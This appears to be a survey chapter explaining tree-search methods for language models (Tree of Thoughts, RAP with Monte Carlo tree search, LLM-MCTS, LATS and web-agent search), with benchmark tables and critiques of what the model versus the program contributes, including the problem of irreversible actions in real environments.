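A 5 × 5 crossword has ten clues and 25 letters, with far too many possible words to list in a prompt. Yao and colleagues used the depth-first version, with each filled-in word as a thought. At each state, the program works out which letters the remaining clues must match, then asks the model five times for candidate words and its confidence in each. It combines the replies into a ranking and follows the top candidate. A new word may not change letters already on the board, so a path has at most ten steps.

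To score a state, the program asks the model about each remaining clue. In one puzzle, the model had filled in "tasks", "motor" and "salon" as the first, second and fourth rows. The first column then had to match t, m, blank, s, blank, with the clue "To heap". The model judged this impossible, and the program went back. (The word "amass" fits the clue and every letter except the t, so the mistake was probably "tasks".)

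The team tested 20 puzzles and limited the search to 100 steps. If the search ended without a full solution, the program returned the deepest state it had reached. The table shows the percentage of letters, words and whole puzzles that each method got right.

| Method, with GPT-4 | Letters | Words | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompting | 38.7 | 14 | 0 |
| Chain of thought | 40.6 | 15.6 | 1 |
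| Tree of Thoughts | 78 | 60 | 20 |
| Tree, with the best state it visited as the answer | 82.4 | 67.5 | 35 |
| Tree without pruning | 65.4 | 41.5 | 5 |
| Tree without backtracking | 54.6 | 20 | 5 |

Since 20% of the puzzles is only four, the figures for words are more reliable, and they show that both pruning and backtracking matter. However, the test without backtracking also stopped after 20 steps instead of 100 and allowed new words to overwrite old ones, so some of the fall from 60% to 20% of words correct may come from the lower step limit.

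Pruning helped on average but sometimes removed the right answer. GPT-4 did not recognize some rare words in these puzzles, such as "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", and judged them impossible. Without pruning, the search reached the correct solutions of four puzzles, three of which the normal version could not solve within 100 steps. It returned only one, because the rule for choosing the final answer picked a different state in the other three. The normal version had the same weakness. The row for the best visited state, chosen using the answer key, shows that the normal version reached the solutions of seven puzzles but returned only four.

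### Creative writing

In the third task, the model gets four random sentences and must write four paragraphs, each ending with one of them. There is no correct answer to check against. The tree is shallow. The model generates five plans, selects the best with five votes, writes five passages from that plan, and selects the best passage with five more votes.

GPT-4 also rated the coherence of the passages from 1 to 10. Over 100 tasks, the average was 6.19 for ordinary prompting, 6.93 for chain-of-thought prompting, which writes a plan before the passage, and 7.56 for the tree. This comparison somewhat favours the tree, because GPT-4 is grading passages it has already voted for. Some of the researchers therefore compared pairs of passages without knowing which method had produced them. They preferred the tree's passage in 41 pairs and the chain's in 21, and found the other 38 about equally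 coherent.

A much simpler method did just as well by GPT-4's ratings. Letting GPT-4 revise its own first draft up to five times raised the score for ordinary prompting from 6.19 to 7.67, slightly above the tree's score. Revising the tree's passages raised their score to 7.91. On this task at least, much of the benefit seems to come from revising the text, with or without a tree.

The tree also helped little on tasks that GPT-4 already did well. Yao and colleagues tried a generic version on 100 questions each from GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts. Accuracy rose from 86% to 90% on GSM8K and from 82% to 83% on StrategyQA.

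### What supplies the transitions, and what remains afterwards

The three tasks divide the work between the model and the program in different ways.

| Task | What proposes thoughts | What supplies transitions | What scores states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | Language model | Language model, which does the arithmetic in text | Language model, with labels |
| Crosswords | Language model | Program, which works out the letters for each remaining clue | Language model, clue by clue |
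| Creative writing | Language model | Nothing beyond appended text | Language model, by vote |

In the Game of 24, the model writes both the operation and its result, and the program reads the remaining numbers from that text. If the model wrote 13 − 9 = 5, the search would continue from the wrong numbers. The model is therefore acting as a small world model, but its task is easy because arithmetic is the same in every game and common in training text. Success here is weak evidence that it could predict states in an environment with unfamiliar rules, such as the table with room for only two stacks. Hamm and Ajanovic split the step in two for their own planning experiments, with one prompt for an action and another for the resulting state. They note that the original method has no separate step for predicting the state.

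The program discards the tree when a game ends, so if 10, 13 and 13 turn up again in another game, the model has to work out again that they are hopeless. Sharon describes the model in such systems as a "stateless component" that the search program calls to get a proposal or a score.

Later work adds a memory outside the model, as Reflexion does for ReAct. *Tree-of-Experience* (2026) stores reasoning patterns from past games and uses them to guide the search in new ones. It solved 85.3% of its games, 20.4 percentage points more than the plain tree in the same experiment, and needed 11.0 model calls per game instead of 51.7. Three other memory systems did worse than the tree with no memory.

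### Graphs, leaner trees and models without a tree

In a tree, every thought extends exactly one earlier thought, so the program cannot merge two partial solutions. *Graph of Thoughts* (Besta, Blach and colleagues, 2023) removes this restriction by arranging thoughts in a network, where one thought can draw on several others. The model can also return to a thought and improve it. This suits problems that split into parts, such as sorting a long list, where the model can sort the pieces separately and then merge them. On sorting, which is another problem that an ordinary program solves exactly, the quality was 62% higher than with Tree of Thoughts and the cost was more than 31% lower.

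The Game of 24 became a standard test for such methods. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) presents a search that solved 81% of its games with fewer tokens than Tree of Thoughts. The method in *Multi-chain Graph Refinement and Selection for Reliable Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) solved all of its games by working forwards from the four numbers and backwards from 24. An ordinary function matches the two halves without calling the model, so part of the score is due to the program rather than the model.

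Meanwhile, models have become much better at the game without tree search. The largest improvement came with reasoning models, which developers train, usually by reinforcement learning, to reason at length in writing before they answer. In *A Fragile Number Sense*, Rahman and Mishra (2025) tested three of them in June 2025. They forbade the models to use code and gave them 25 games in a single prompt, first an easier set and then a harder one.

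| Reasoning model | Easier games solved (%) | Harder games solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86 | 65 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 85 | 22 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 62 | 32 |

The most common mistake was to answer that a solvable game had no solution. After one such answer, a model was more likely to give that answer again for later games, so putting 25 games into one prompt may have lowered the scores. Rahman and Mishra concluded that language models persistently struggle with this kind of trial-and-error search.

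Results from later that year suggest that the difficulty was shrinking fast, at least for some models. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 50 solvable and 50 unsolvable games, classified by an exhaustive program. DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode solved 98% of the solvable games, Gemini 3 solved 94%, and Qwen3-4B, an open model with only 4 billion weights, solved 81%. The games were randomly generated, so these scores are not directly comparable with GPT-4's 74% on a hard selection.

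The amount of reasoning probably still matters. GPT-5.1, which the team ran only at its low reasoning setting, solved 14%. The small Qwen model, despite scoring 81%, recognized only 17% of the unsolvable games. An exhaustive search can show that a game has no solution by trying every sequence, but a model that stops after a few promising ideas cannot.

Even a model without long reasoning can now do well with a little scaffolding. In *MIRAGE* (2026), a small selector chooses which perspective to put in the prompt for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast Google model. The system solved 99.2% of its games, using an average of 1.13 perspectives per game. In 2023, a program had to compare dozens of partial solutions for GPT-4 to reach 74%.

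## Reasoning via Planning: Monte Carlo tree search with the model as its own simulator

Tree of Thoughts uses the model to rate how promising a partial solution is. Monte Carlo tree search instead continues the partial solution to an end point, records how well it turned out, and uses that record to decide where to search next. To do this, it needs a way to predict what each action leads to. In a board game, the rules provide this. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Reasoning via Planning (RAP), which prompts the language model itself to make these predictions.

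### How Monte Carlo tree search works

Researchers developed Monte Carlo tree search for games, especially Go, where nobody had a good formula for scoring a half-finished position. Rémi Coulom named it in 2006. That same year, Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), the rule that most versions use to choose between actions. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined the method with neural networks.

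The program stores a tree in which each node is a state and each branch is an action. For every action it keeps a count of visits, N, and an estimate of the reward that follows, Q. It then repeats a cycle of four phases until its budget runs out:

1. **Selection.** It starts at the root and follows the tree downwards, choosing an action at each node with UCT, until it reaches a node that has no branches yet.
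2. **Expansion.** It adds one or more of the states that can follow.
3. **Simulation.** It continues from a new state to an end point, choosing actions in some quick way. The simplest version picks them at random. This continuation is a rollout.
4. **Backpropagation.** It carries the result back up the path and updates N and Q for every action on it.

In state $s$, UCT picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

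$$Q(s,a)+w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(c(s,a))}}$$

Here $N(s)$ is the number of visits to $s$, $c(s,a)$ is the child state that action $a$ leads to, and $w$ is a weight that the designer sets. The first term favours actions that have done well so far. The second is large for actions with few visits, and it grows a little each time the program visits $s$ and picks another action. An action with a weak early result can therefore still be tried later, whereas Tree of Thoughts permanently discards a state that drops out of the best few.

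Suppose the program has visited a state ten times and tried three actions from it.

| Action | Q | Visits | Score with w = 1 | Score with w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 6 | 1.22 | 0.79 |
| Second | 0.5 | 3 | 1.38 | 0.76 |
| Third | 0.2 | 1 | 1.72 | 0.66 |

With w = 1, the program picks the third action even though it has the lowest Q, because a single visit is weak evidence. With w = 0.3, it picks the first.

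Suppose w = 1 and the rollout below the third action succeeds, with a reward of 1. If Q is the average of the results so far, it rises from 0.2 to (0.2 + 1)/2 = 0.6. The action now has two visits and the parent has eleven, so the three scores become 1.23, 1.39 and 1.69, and the program picks the third action again in the next cycle. If the rollout had failed, with a reward of 0, Q would have fallen to 0.1 and the score to 1.19, and the program would have picked the second action next. The program makes the same kind of update at every level up to the root. Q changes less for actions with many visits, so one success would have raised the first action's Q only from 0.6 to 0.66.

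### One frozen model, several prompts

RAP uses separate prompts to get possible actions, the next state and, on some tasks, a score from the same frozen model. Hao and colleagues applied this to three tasks.

| Task | State | Action | Transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | The position of each block | Move a block | The new positions |
| GSM8K (school math problems) | The values worked out so far | Ask a subquestion | The answer to it |
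| PrOntoQA (logic puzzles) | The fact currently under consideration | Choose a rule | The fact that follows |

In a PrOntoQA puzzle, for instance, the state might be "Polly is an insect". The model chooses the rule that each insect is an arthropod, and the next state is "Polly is an arthropod".

Four kinds of reward can score a step, and each task uses its own combination:

- The first is the probability that the model assigns to the action in the current state.
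- For the second, the program samples the next state several times and takes the share of the most common answer, much like a self-consistency vote.
- The third comes from a prompt that asks whether the step is correct. The reward is the probability that the model's next word is "Yes".
- The last is any rule that suits the task, such as counting how many of the goal's conditions a state meets.

The first and third need the model's token probabilities, which companies that sell access to a model often don't provide. For this reason, *Chain-in-Tree* (2025) had to use a different evaluator when it ran RAP on Blocksworld with Claude models.

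Each step in the tree takes several model calls, so RAP runs only ten or twenty cycles per problem and changes the standard algorithm to get more from each one. A math problem has too many possible subquestions to list, so the program samples a fixed number from the model. An untried action has no Q yet, so RAP substitutes a reward that takes little compute to calculate, such as the model's "Yes" probability. During rollouts, the program takes the action with the highest such reward at each step instead of choosing at random. It usually returns the path from the cycle with the highest total reward, because Hao and colleagues found that this often worked best.

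*MASTER* (2025) criticizes RAP for running only one simulation per node, which may poorly estimate the real reward. Monte Carlo tree search normally runs one rollout per cycle, but it compensates with many cycles. RAP runs only twenty, so many states get one or two visits and their averages are unreliable. RAP therefore depends much more on its step-by-step rewards than a Go program does on its initial estimates.

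### Blocksworld

In the earlier three-block problem, C is on A, B is alone on the table, and the goal is A on B on C. RAP's program lists the two legal actions, unstacking C and picking up B. Picking up B and stacking it on C looks promising because it meets one of the goal's two conditions. But it leaves A at the bottom of the tower, so the rollout is likely to run to the depth limit without reaching the goal, and backpropagation then gives this opening a modest value. UCT's second term leads the search to try unstacking C as well, even though none of the first three actions on the correct route meets a goal condition. Hao and colleagues describe a similar case in their experiment. Chain of thought met the goal's conditions in the wrong order and failed. RAP made the same mistake in its first cycles, then tried other paths and found a valid plan.

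The experiments used LLaMA-33B, an open model from Meta with 33 billion weights, on problems with up to five blocks. The shortest plan took two actions in 30 problems, four in 57 and six in 114. The table shows the percentage solved.

| Method | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, chain of thought | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| LLaMA-33B, best of ten chains | 23 | 7 | 0 |
| LLaMA-33B, RAP with 10 cycles | 100 | 86 | 26 |
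| LLaMA-33B, RAP with 20 cycles | 100 | 88 | 42 |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 50 | 63 | 40 |

The second row uses oracle feedback, and it still barely improves on a single chain.

The paper's headline result is that LLaMA-33B with RAP beat GPT-4 by 33% in relative terms, solving about 64% of the 201 problems to GPT-4's 48% or so. The lead comes from the shorter problems. On six-step problems, RAP solved 42% and GPT-4 solved 40%, a difference of about two problems. GPT-4 also wrote only one plan per problem, while RAP ran twenty search cycles. Search helped a weak model a great deal, but the paper doesn't test RAP on GPT-4, so the results don't show how much search would help a strong one.

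Hao and colleagues then tried a stronger open model, Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, on all 602 problems, with ten cycles per problem. In the easy setting, the worked examples in the prompt had plans as long as the problem's shortest solution, which requires knowing that length in advance. In the hard setting, the examples came from the whole range of plan lengths.

| Setting and method | 2 steps | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | All |
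|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, chain of thought (%) | 49 | 18 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Easy, RAP (%) | 100 | 99 | 75 | 61 | 32 | 32 | 65 |
| Hard, chain of thought (%) | 22 | 14 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Hard, RAP (%) | 67 | 76 | 74 | 48 | 17 | 9 | 51 |

Matching the length of the examples to the problem raised RAP's success rate on twelve-step problems from 9% to 32%. RAP also had an improved prompt in these tests. As the search moves deeper, the remaining problem gets shorter than the examples, so the program cuts the beginning off each example to match. Hao and colleagues report that this helped significantly, especially on hard problems.

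### Word problems and proofs

On GSM8K, LLaMA-33B solved 29.4% of the problems with a single chain of thought and 46.8% with self-consistency, a vote among ten chains. RAP solved 40.0% with one cycle and 48.6% with ten, rising to 51.6% when it also combined the answers from its different paths. Self-consistency therefore gave most of the gain over a single chain. RAP beat it by 1.8 points, or 4.8 with the combined answers, but used more computation because it samples each intermediate answer several times to measure agreement.

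RAP computes Q differently for these problems. It averages the reward over the remaining steps of a path, so that a long path doesn't score higher just for having more steps. It then keeps the best of these averages instead of the mean over all visits, so a step with one good continuation and several bad ones keeps its high value. This suits problems where the solver needs only one path that works and no opponent will choose the bad continuations.

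The gain on PrOntoQA was clearer. On 500 puzzles that needed three to five steps of deduction, RAP with 20 cycles gave the right answer 94.2% of the time, compared with 87.8% for chain of thought and 89.8% for a vote among 20 chains. Each answer is "true" or "false", so a wrong proof can reach the right answer by luck. When the whole proof had to be right, RAP scored 78.8% and chain of thought 64.8%.

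In these two tasks, acting as a "world model" means little more than ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning. The model predicts the next state by answering a subquestion or applying one rule of logic. It can make mistakes, but there is no separate environment for it to predict. Wei and colleagues list RAP among the methods whose environment is the growing text, a description that fits math and logic better than Blocksworld.

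A later comparison in *LLM Reasoners*, by some of the same researchers, shows how uneven the benefit is. They ran three methods on Llama 2 70B, with at most ten paths explored per problem, and got these success rates. (Tree of Thoughts is in its breadth-first version.)

| Task | Chain of thought (%) | Tree of Thoughts (%) | RAP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 5 | 9 | 51 |
| GSM8K | 54 | 58 | 64 |
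| AQuA (algebra questions) | 34 | 42 | 47 |
| PrOntoQA | 58 | 52 | 59 |
| Game of 24 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| StrategyQA | 76 | 76 | 77 |

RAP did best on every task, leading Tree of Thoughts by 42 points on Blocksworld and by at most seven on any other task. *LLM Reasoners* attributes the Blocksworld lead to the explicit world model, which lets the language model choose its next move from the current state instead of reconstructing that state from a list of past moves.

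### What the program supplied in Blocksworld

Blocksworld is also the task in which RAP's program did the most work itself. It supplied three things:

- **The legal actions.** At each state, the program applied the rules of Blocksworld to work out which actions were possible, and RAP considered only those. Its plans could therefore include an illegal move only if a predicted state was wrong.
- **The bookkeeping.** The model described what an action changed, for example that the hand was empty and now holds the brown block. The program added the new conditions to the state and removed those that were no longer true. Blocks that the action didn't affect stayed where they were without any help from the model.
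- **The goal reward.** The program compared each predicted state with the goal, gave a reward that grew with the number of conditions met, and added a very large one when the state met them all. The search could therefore recognize a finished plan without asking the model.

The prompt for predicting states also contained the rules in plain English, followed by worked examples for the relevant type of action. For "pick up", the prompt gave two solved cases of picking up a block and a third for the model to complete.

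The model therefore had a narrow task as a simulator. A program that can list the legal actions already contains the conditions for each one, so adding the effects of the four actions would make it an exact world model. Five blocks and one gripper allow only 866 states, so breadth-first search on exact rules would solve every problem in the first experiment almost instantly. Katz and colleagues object that recent methods for planning with language models give up soundness (returning only plans that work) and completeness (finding a plan whenever one exists). RAP guarantees neither, because a predicted state may be wrong and the search may not find a solution in twenty cycles.

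The program did not do everything, though. Hao and colleagues also tested RAP on Blocksworld with different rewards. Their usual combination of rewards scored 88%, the same as on the four-step problems, so they probably used those problems for this test.

| Rewards in use | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| The model's judgement of whether the step is good | 14 |
| Goal conditions met | 21 |
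| The model's probability for the action | 46 |
| Action probability and goal conditions | 88 |
| All three | 91 |

Without any reward, the search solved almost nothing, even though it had the list of legal actions and the tracked states. The model's preferences among legal actions were the most useful single signal and helped more than the program's goal count. Some of the information in those preferences may come from the four solved examples in the prompt, but the model still has to apply them to a new arrangement of blocks. Asking the model directly to judge a step worked much worse. Hao and colleagues explain that a person or model can't easily tell whether a move in Blocksworld is good without thinking several moves ahead.

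These tests vary the rewards but not the world model. None replaces the model's predicted states with exact ones to measure how many failures came from wrong predictions. The comparison with Tree of Thoughts doesn't isolate the effect of the predictions either, because RAP's explicit state also let it use extra rewards. The 42-point lead therefore reflects both the predictions and how the program could use them.

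### Does RAP give the model a world model?

Hao and colleagues argue that language models fail at planning because they lack an internal world model, and that RAP provides one. But RAP gets its predictions from the same model with the same weights, so it adds no knowledge of Blocksworld. Hao and colleagues can be right on both points only if the model can predict the result of a single action when prompted to, but doesn't keep track of the results when it writes a plan all at once. That is plausible, and the Blocksworld results are consistent with it. The scaffold obtains the predictions one at a time, stores them, and presents each new state as a fresh problem without the history, which the paper says makes the last few steps much easier.

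The paper's introduction also describes backpropagation as updating the model's "beliefs" about its reasoning steps. Those beliefs are the Q values, which the program stores in its tree. The prompts printed in the paper contain states, actions and rules but no Q values, so the model never receives them. As in Tree of Thoughts, the program does not use the tree again after it finishes a problem.

*Language Models, Agent Models, and World Models*, whose first author is RAP's senior author, is more cautious on this point. It notes that chess and Go have perfect world models, since each move has one known result, while the real world's dynamics are complex and uncertain. It adds that models trained only on text lack grounding in physical experience. Hao and colleagues name the frozen model as a limitation, because its abilities may not go beyond those it gained in pretraining, and suggest fine-tuning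 it to be a better world model. Li and colleagues classify RAP as prompt-based simulation, which they distinguish from a model trained on records of an environment.

If the table had room for only two stacks, RAP's list of legal actions and the English rules in its prompt would both still allow a third. RAP never compares its predictions with a real table, so no number of cycles would correct the mistake. Language Agent Tree Search, a later method, takes its transitions from the real environment instead. Other researchers have measured how accurate language models are as simulators.

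### Household planning with a guessed map

*Large Language Models as Commonsense Knowledge for Large-Scale Task Planning* (2023) combined the same search algorithm with a language model in a different way. Its method, LLM-MCTS, works in VirtualHome, a simulated apartment with hundreds of objects and containers. The agent gets an instruction such as "Put one apple inside the fridge". It sees only part of the apartment at a time, so it needs some idea of where the apple is before it can plan.

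The program gets this by prompting GPT-3.5 for the likely positions of each object. The prompt includes examples, such as a strawberry that may be inside the fridge or on the kitchen table. The program repeats the question several times, counts the answers and turns the counts into probabilities. Places missing from the answers still get a probability of about 0.001, in case the model is wrong. Suppose that six answers out of ten put the apple in the fridge, three on the kitchen table and one on the kitchen counter. If the agent opens the fridge and finds no apple, the program sets the fridge's probability to zero and rescales the rest, so the table's probability rises from 0.3 to about 0.75 and the counter's from 0.1 to about 0.25.

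*Large Language Models as Commonsense Knowledge for Large-Scale Task Planning* lists a condition and an effect for each action in its supplement, and these rules did not come from the language model. To grab an object, for example, the agent must be close to it and have nothing in its hand, and afterwards it is holding the object. So the paper uses "world model" in a different sense from RAP. The language model guesses the hidden parts of the current state, while the written rules predict how an action will change it.

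GPT-3.5 also guides the search. Its prompt contains the goal, the actions completed so far and the visible objects. It proposes the next actions, and the program uses these proposals to decide which branches to try first.

| Method and task | What proposes actions | What supplies transitions | What scores results |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAP on Blocksworld | Program, which lists the legal actions | Language model for the changes, program for the bookkeeping | Language model's action probability, program's goal count |
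| RAP on GSM8K and PrOntoQA | Language model | Language model | Language model |
| LLM-MCTS in VirtualHome | Language model, with the nearest valid action substituted if necessary | Written rules, applied to positions that the language model guessed | Random rollouts |

On complex and unfamiliar tasks, LLM-MCTS did much better than either search alone or the language model choosing actions by itself. The paper's explanation is that when a description of the world is much shorter than a description of the right action for every situation, it is probably better to use the language model as a model of the world and let a search find the actions. Household tasks fit this pattern because a list of where people usually keep things is short, but the right sequence of actions differs for every combination of objects and places.

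Most of the method's failures came from the proposed actions. In one, the task was to put a fork on the coffee table, and GPT-3.5 proposed walking to the fork, which wasn't in view. The written conditions blocked this, so the program substituted the most similar valid action, walking to a knife, which the agent kept repeating. The model also often proposed opening the fridge from too far away. VirtualHome requires the agent to walk up to an object first, which the model may not have known because its prompt had no rule about distance.

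Other failures came from wrong predictions about where objects were. In one task, GPT-3.5 predicted that the apple was on a coffee table in the living room and on a nightstand in the bedroom, and the agent searched both rooms before it went to the kitchen.

The benchmark favours this use of a language model because VirtualHome samples object positions from a distribution that its designers based on common sense. A model trained on text about ordinary homes will tend to guess these positions well. If an apartment's owner kept the forks in the bathroom cabinet, the guesses would send the agent to the wrong rooms first, and it would learn where the forks were only by looking there. The probabilities would then be correct for that one search, but GPT-3.5 would still predict that the forks were in the kitchen.

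## Language Agent Tree Search: Monte Carlo tree search in a real environment

RAP searches over states that the language model predicts, and nothing corrects a wrong prediction. ReAct gets real observations but follows a single line of actions. Language Agent Tree Search (LATS) combines the two by running Monte Carlo tree search over ReAct's thoughts and actions and carrying out every candidate action in the environment. In *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024) stress that LATS, unlike RAP, needs no world model because the environment supplies the transitions.

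### The six operations

Each node of the tree holds the task and every action and observation on the path to that node. The program repeats six operations until it succeeds or reaches its limit, which was 50 attempts per question on HotpotQA.

1. **Selection.** The program picks a node without children by the UCT rule, as RAP does.
2. **Expansion.** The model proposes several next actions, usually five. The program carries out all of them and stores each one in a new child node, together with the observation it brought back.
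3. **Evaluation.** The model reads the path to each new child, including the latest observation, and gives it a score.
4. **Simulation.** The program continues from the child with the highest value, proposing and scoring new actions at each step, until it reaches an end point such as a submitted answer.
5. **Backpropagation.** The program updates the values along the path with the attempt's reward, as in RAP.
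6. **Reflection.** After a failed attempt, the model writes what went wrong and what to try instead, as in Reflexion. The program adds this text and the failed attempt to the prompts for later actions and scores.

The value of a new node $s$ combines two numbers:

$$V(s)=\lambda\,LM(s)+(1-\lambda)\,SC(s)$$

$LM(s)$ is the model's score. $SC(s)$ is a self-consistency score, which is higher when the model proposes the same action several times from the same state. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 on HotpotQA and 0.8 on WebShop and the programming tasks. If the model scores a node at 0.8 and three of its five samples proposed the action that led there, the self-consistency score is 0.6. The node's value is then 0.70 with $\lambda = 0.5$ and 0.76 with $\lambda = 0.8$.

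The model gives its score after the action has taken effect. If a Wikipedia search returns no page, the model can take that into account, whereas in Tree of Thoughts it can use only its own text.

On programming tasks, each action is a complete solution, so there is nothing to simulate. The model first writes up to four tests per problem, the scaffold runs each solution on them, and the share of tests passed is the reward. The solution with the highest value is then run on the benchmark's real tests, which the search never uses.

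| Task | What proposes actions | What supplies transitions | What scores results |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Language model | Wikipedia tools | Language model along the way, answer key at the end |
| WebShop | Language model | Simulated shop | Language model along the way, shop's reward at the end |
| Programming | Language model | Test runs and error messages | Tests that the language model wrote |

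### Results with GPT-3.5

Most of the experiments used GPT-3.5. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Method, with GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | WebShop | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 32 | 28 | 56.9 | 67.0 |
| ReAct, best of k | 38 | 32 | not given | not given |
| Reflexion | 51 | 35 | 68.1 | 70.0 |
| LATS | 63 | 38 | 83.8 | 81.1 |

LATS did best in every column, but the samples were small. The WebShop test had 50 requests, so the rise from 28% to 38% is five more successful purchases, and LATS made three more than the best of 30 ReAct attempts. Reflexion's 35% isn't a whole number of requests out of 50, so it may come from a different sample. The average WebShop score, which gives partial credit for matching some of the requested features, rose more clearly, from 53.8 to 75.9. Human experts scored 82.1.

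The programming results are the most convincing, because the search had no access to the real tests and HumanEval has 164 problems. The gap between LATS and Reflexion was much smaller with GPT-4, a stronger model. LATS solved 92.7% of HumanEval with it, about three problems more than Reflexion.

### What did the work on HotpotQA

The gain over ReAct is largest on HotpotQA, where the search also had the most help. As in the Reflexion experiment, the agent finds out whether each answer it submits is right. A wrong answer uses up only one of its 50 attempts, and the search stops at the first right one.

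This oracle feedback doesn't explain the whole gain, because taking the best of 250 ReAct attempts, five times as many as LATS made, reached 42%. Zhou and colleagues also removed parts of LATS to see which ones mattered.

| Version of LATS | HotpotQA (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete | 63 |
| Without reflections | 58 |
| With depth-first search instead of Monte Carlo tree search | 42 |
| Without the model's scores | 37 |

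Without the model's scores, LATS did no better than the best of several ReAct attempts. Only the reward at the end of an attempt was left to guide the search, and that reward is rare and usually just right or wrong. The depth-first version still used the scores to drop weak branches, but it could not shift effort between branches as results came in. Reflections added only five points to LATS, while Reflexion added 19 to ReAct, so search and reflection probably fix many of the same mistakes.

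With 100 questions, a score near 60% is uncertain by almost ten points either way, so the drop of five points could easily be due to chance. The study also reports both 39% and 49% for Tree of Thoughts with ReAct prompts under the same settings.

Another comparison casts more doubt on the idea that the environment drives the gain. Zhou and colleagues also ran LATS on HotpotQA without the Wikipedia tools, so that the model had to answer from memory. It got 62% of the questions right, one question fewer than with the tools. Starting from memory and switching to Wikipedia only after failure gave 71%, so looking things up does help with some questions. But the model evidently had many of the answers in its weights, and much of what LATS did was sample answers until one matched the answer key.

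The search also uses many tokens. LATS averaged about 173,000 tokens for each question it solved, slightly fewer than RAP and about 18% fewer than Tree of Thoughts. Zhou and colleagues recommend LATS for difficult tasks, or where accuracy matters more than efficiency.

### Actions that nobody can undo

Monte Carlo tree search has to return to earlier states. Zhou and colleagues argue that this is easy for language models, because the program can put the earlier text back into the prompt. But this restores only what the model reads. The environment itself returns to its earlier state only if the actions didn't change it or the program can reset it. This is easy in these benchmarks, because a Wikipedia search changes nothing, tests can run again, and WebShop is a simulation that the program can reset.

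Suppose instead that an agent has to email a client a revised price. In the expansion step, the model would write five versions and the program would send all five. The client would still have all five emails after the search dropped four of the branches, and the client's reply would depend on all of them.

A real shop would cause similar problems. Every finished attempt in WebShop ends with a purchase, and LATS had up to 30 attempts per request. A customer could end up with 30 orders, and the shop wouldn't provide a score for how well each item matched the request. Returning an item takes time and may cost money, so it wouldn't restore the original state.

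Zhou and colleagues list the need to revert to earlier states as a limitation, but they also say that many environments allow this and that other researchers had overlooked the feature.

### Tree search on websites

WebArena tests agents on working copies of popular kinds of websites, such as a shop, a forum and a code-hosting site. In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024) tested a simpler search than LATS on WebArena and on VisualWebArena, a version with images. Their program keeps a list of pages the agent has reached and extends the most promising one first. To score a page, GPT-4o judges from screenshots whether the task is complete (1), on the right track (0.5) or failing (0), and the program averages 20 of these judgements.

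Returning to an earlier page is awkward even on a copied website, because the browser's back button may lose the scroll position and any text the agent has typed. The program therefore resets the site and replays every action up to that page.

Search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena and from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena. On 200 VisualWebArena tasks, tree search reached 37.0%, up from 24.5% without search, while using the same scorer to choose among complete attempts levelled off at 30% after about seven attempts. But search can require up to twenty times as many model calls. Better engineering of the agent also gave larger gains, as other agents in the WebArena comparison reached up to 45.7% without this search, some by using website-specific guidelines or a clearer representation of each page.

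Koh and colleagues cite placing an order as an action that is hard to undo, and suggest a classifier that stops the search from taking such actions. That would protect the customer, but an agent that can never place an order can't finish a shopping task.

A later system, *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025), takes destructive actions, which change stored data, but delays them. Before acting, it treats actions such as scrolling as safe, and most button clicks and the Enter key as possibly destructive. Afterwards it checks the browser's network traffic, since requests that only fetch data are normally harmless, unlike those that submit or delete it. If an action was destructive, WebOperator marks all earlier states as unreachable and makes the current page the new root of the tree. To return to a safe state, it replays the steps in a second browser tab and compares each page with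 a saved copy. If a page doesn't match, it gives up without touching the main tab.

With GPT-4o, WebOperator solved 54.6% of WebArena tasks, compared with 19.2% to 37.2% for earlier tree searches. Most of that lead seems to come from a better basic agent. On a subset of 155 tasks, WebOperator's components had the following effects.

| Version, with GPT-4o | Tasks solved | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
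| ReAct agent | 74 | 47.7 |
| With better action proposals, no tree | 85 | 54.8 |
| Plus ordinary tree search | 80 | 51.6 |
| Plus handling of destructive actions and saved checkpoints | 80 | 51.6 |
| Plus a new rule for choosing the next action | 91 | 58.7 |
| Plus checks in a second tab | 93 | 60.0 |

Ordinary tree search solved five fewer tasks than the same agent without a tree. Search helped only with the rule for choosing actions, which prefers safe actions early and delays destructive actions and stopping. Even then, it solved only eight more tasks than the best version without a tree.

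### Saving the state, or never going back

Software projects are easier to restore, because a program can save a snapshot of all the code. *DeltaBox* (2026) presents a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, that can save and restore its state within milliseconds, partly to support searches like LATS. Restoring the sandbox does not undo effects outside it, such as an email that has already been sent.

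TreeFlex (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses snapshots but replaces UCT with the model's own judgement. The model reads a short summary of every saved state, picks one to resume and writes an instruction for what to do there. A model with 9 billion weights, trained to do this by reinforcement learning, resolved 54.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, compared with 43.3% for FoldAgent, a rival system trained from the same model. Before training, a better prompt raised FoldAgent from 31.7% to 49.5%, close to TreeFlex's 51.1%. But training FoldAgent with that prompt lowered its score to 45.2%, so the prompt closed only a small part of the gap between the trained systems.

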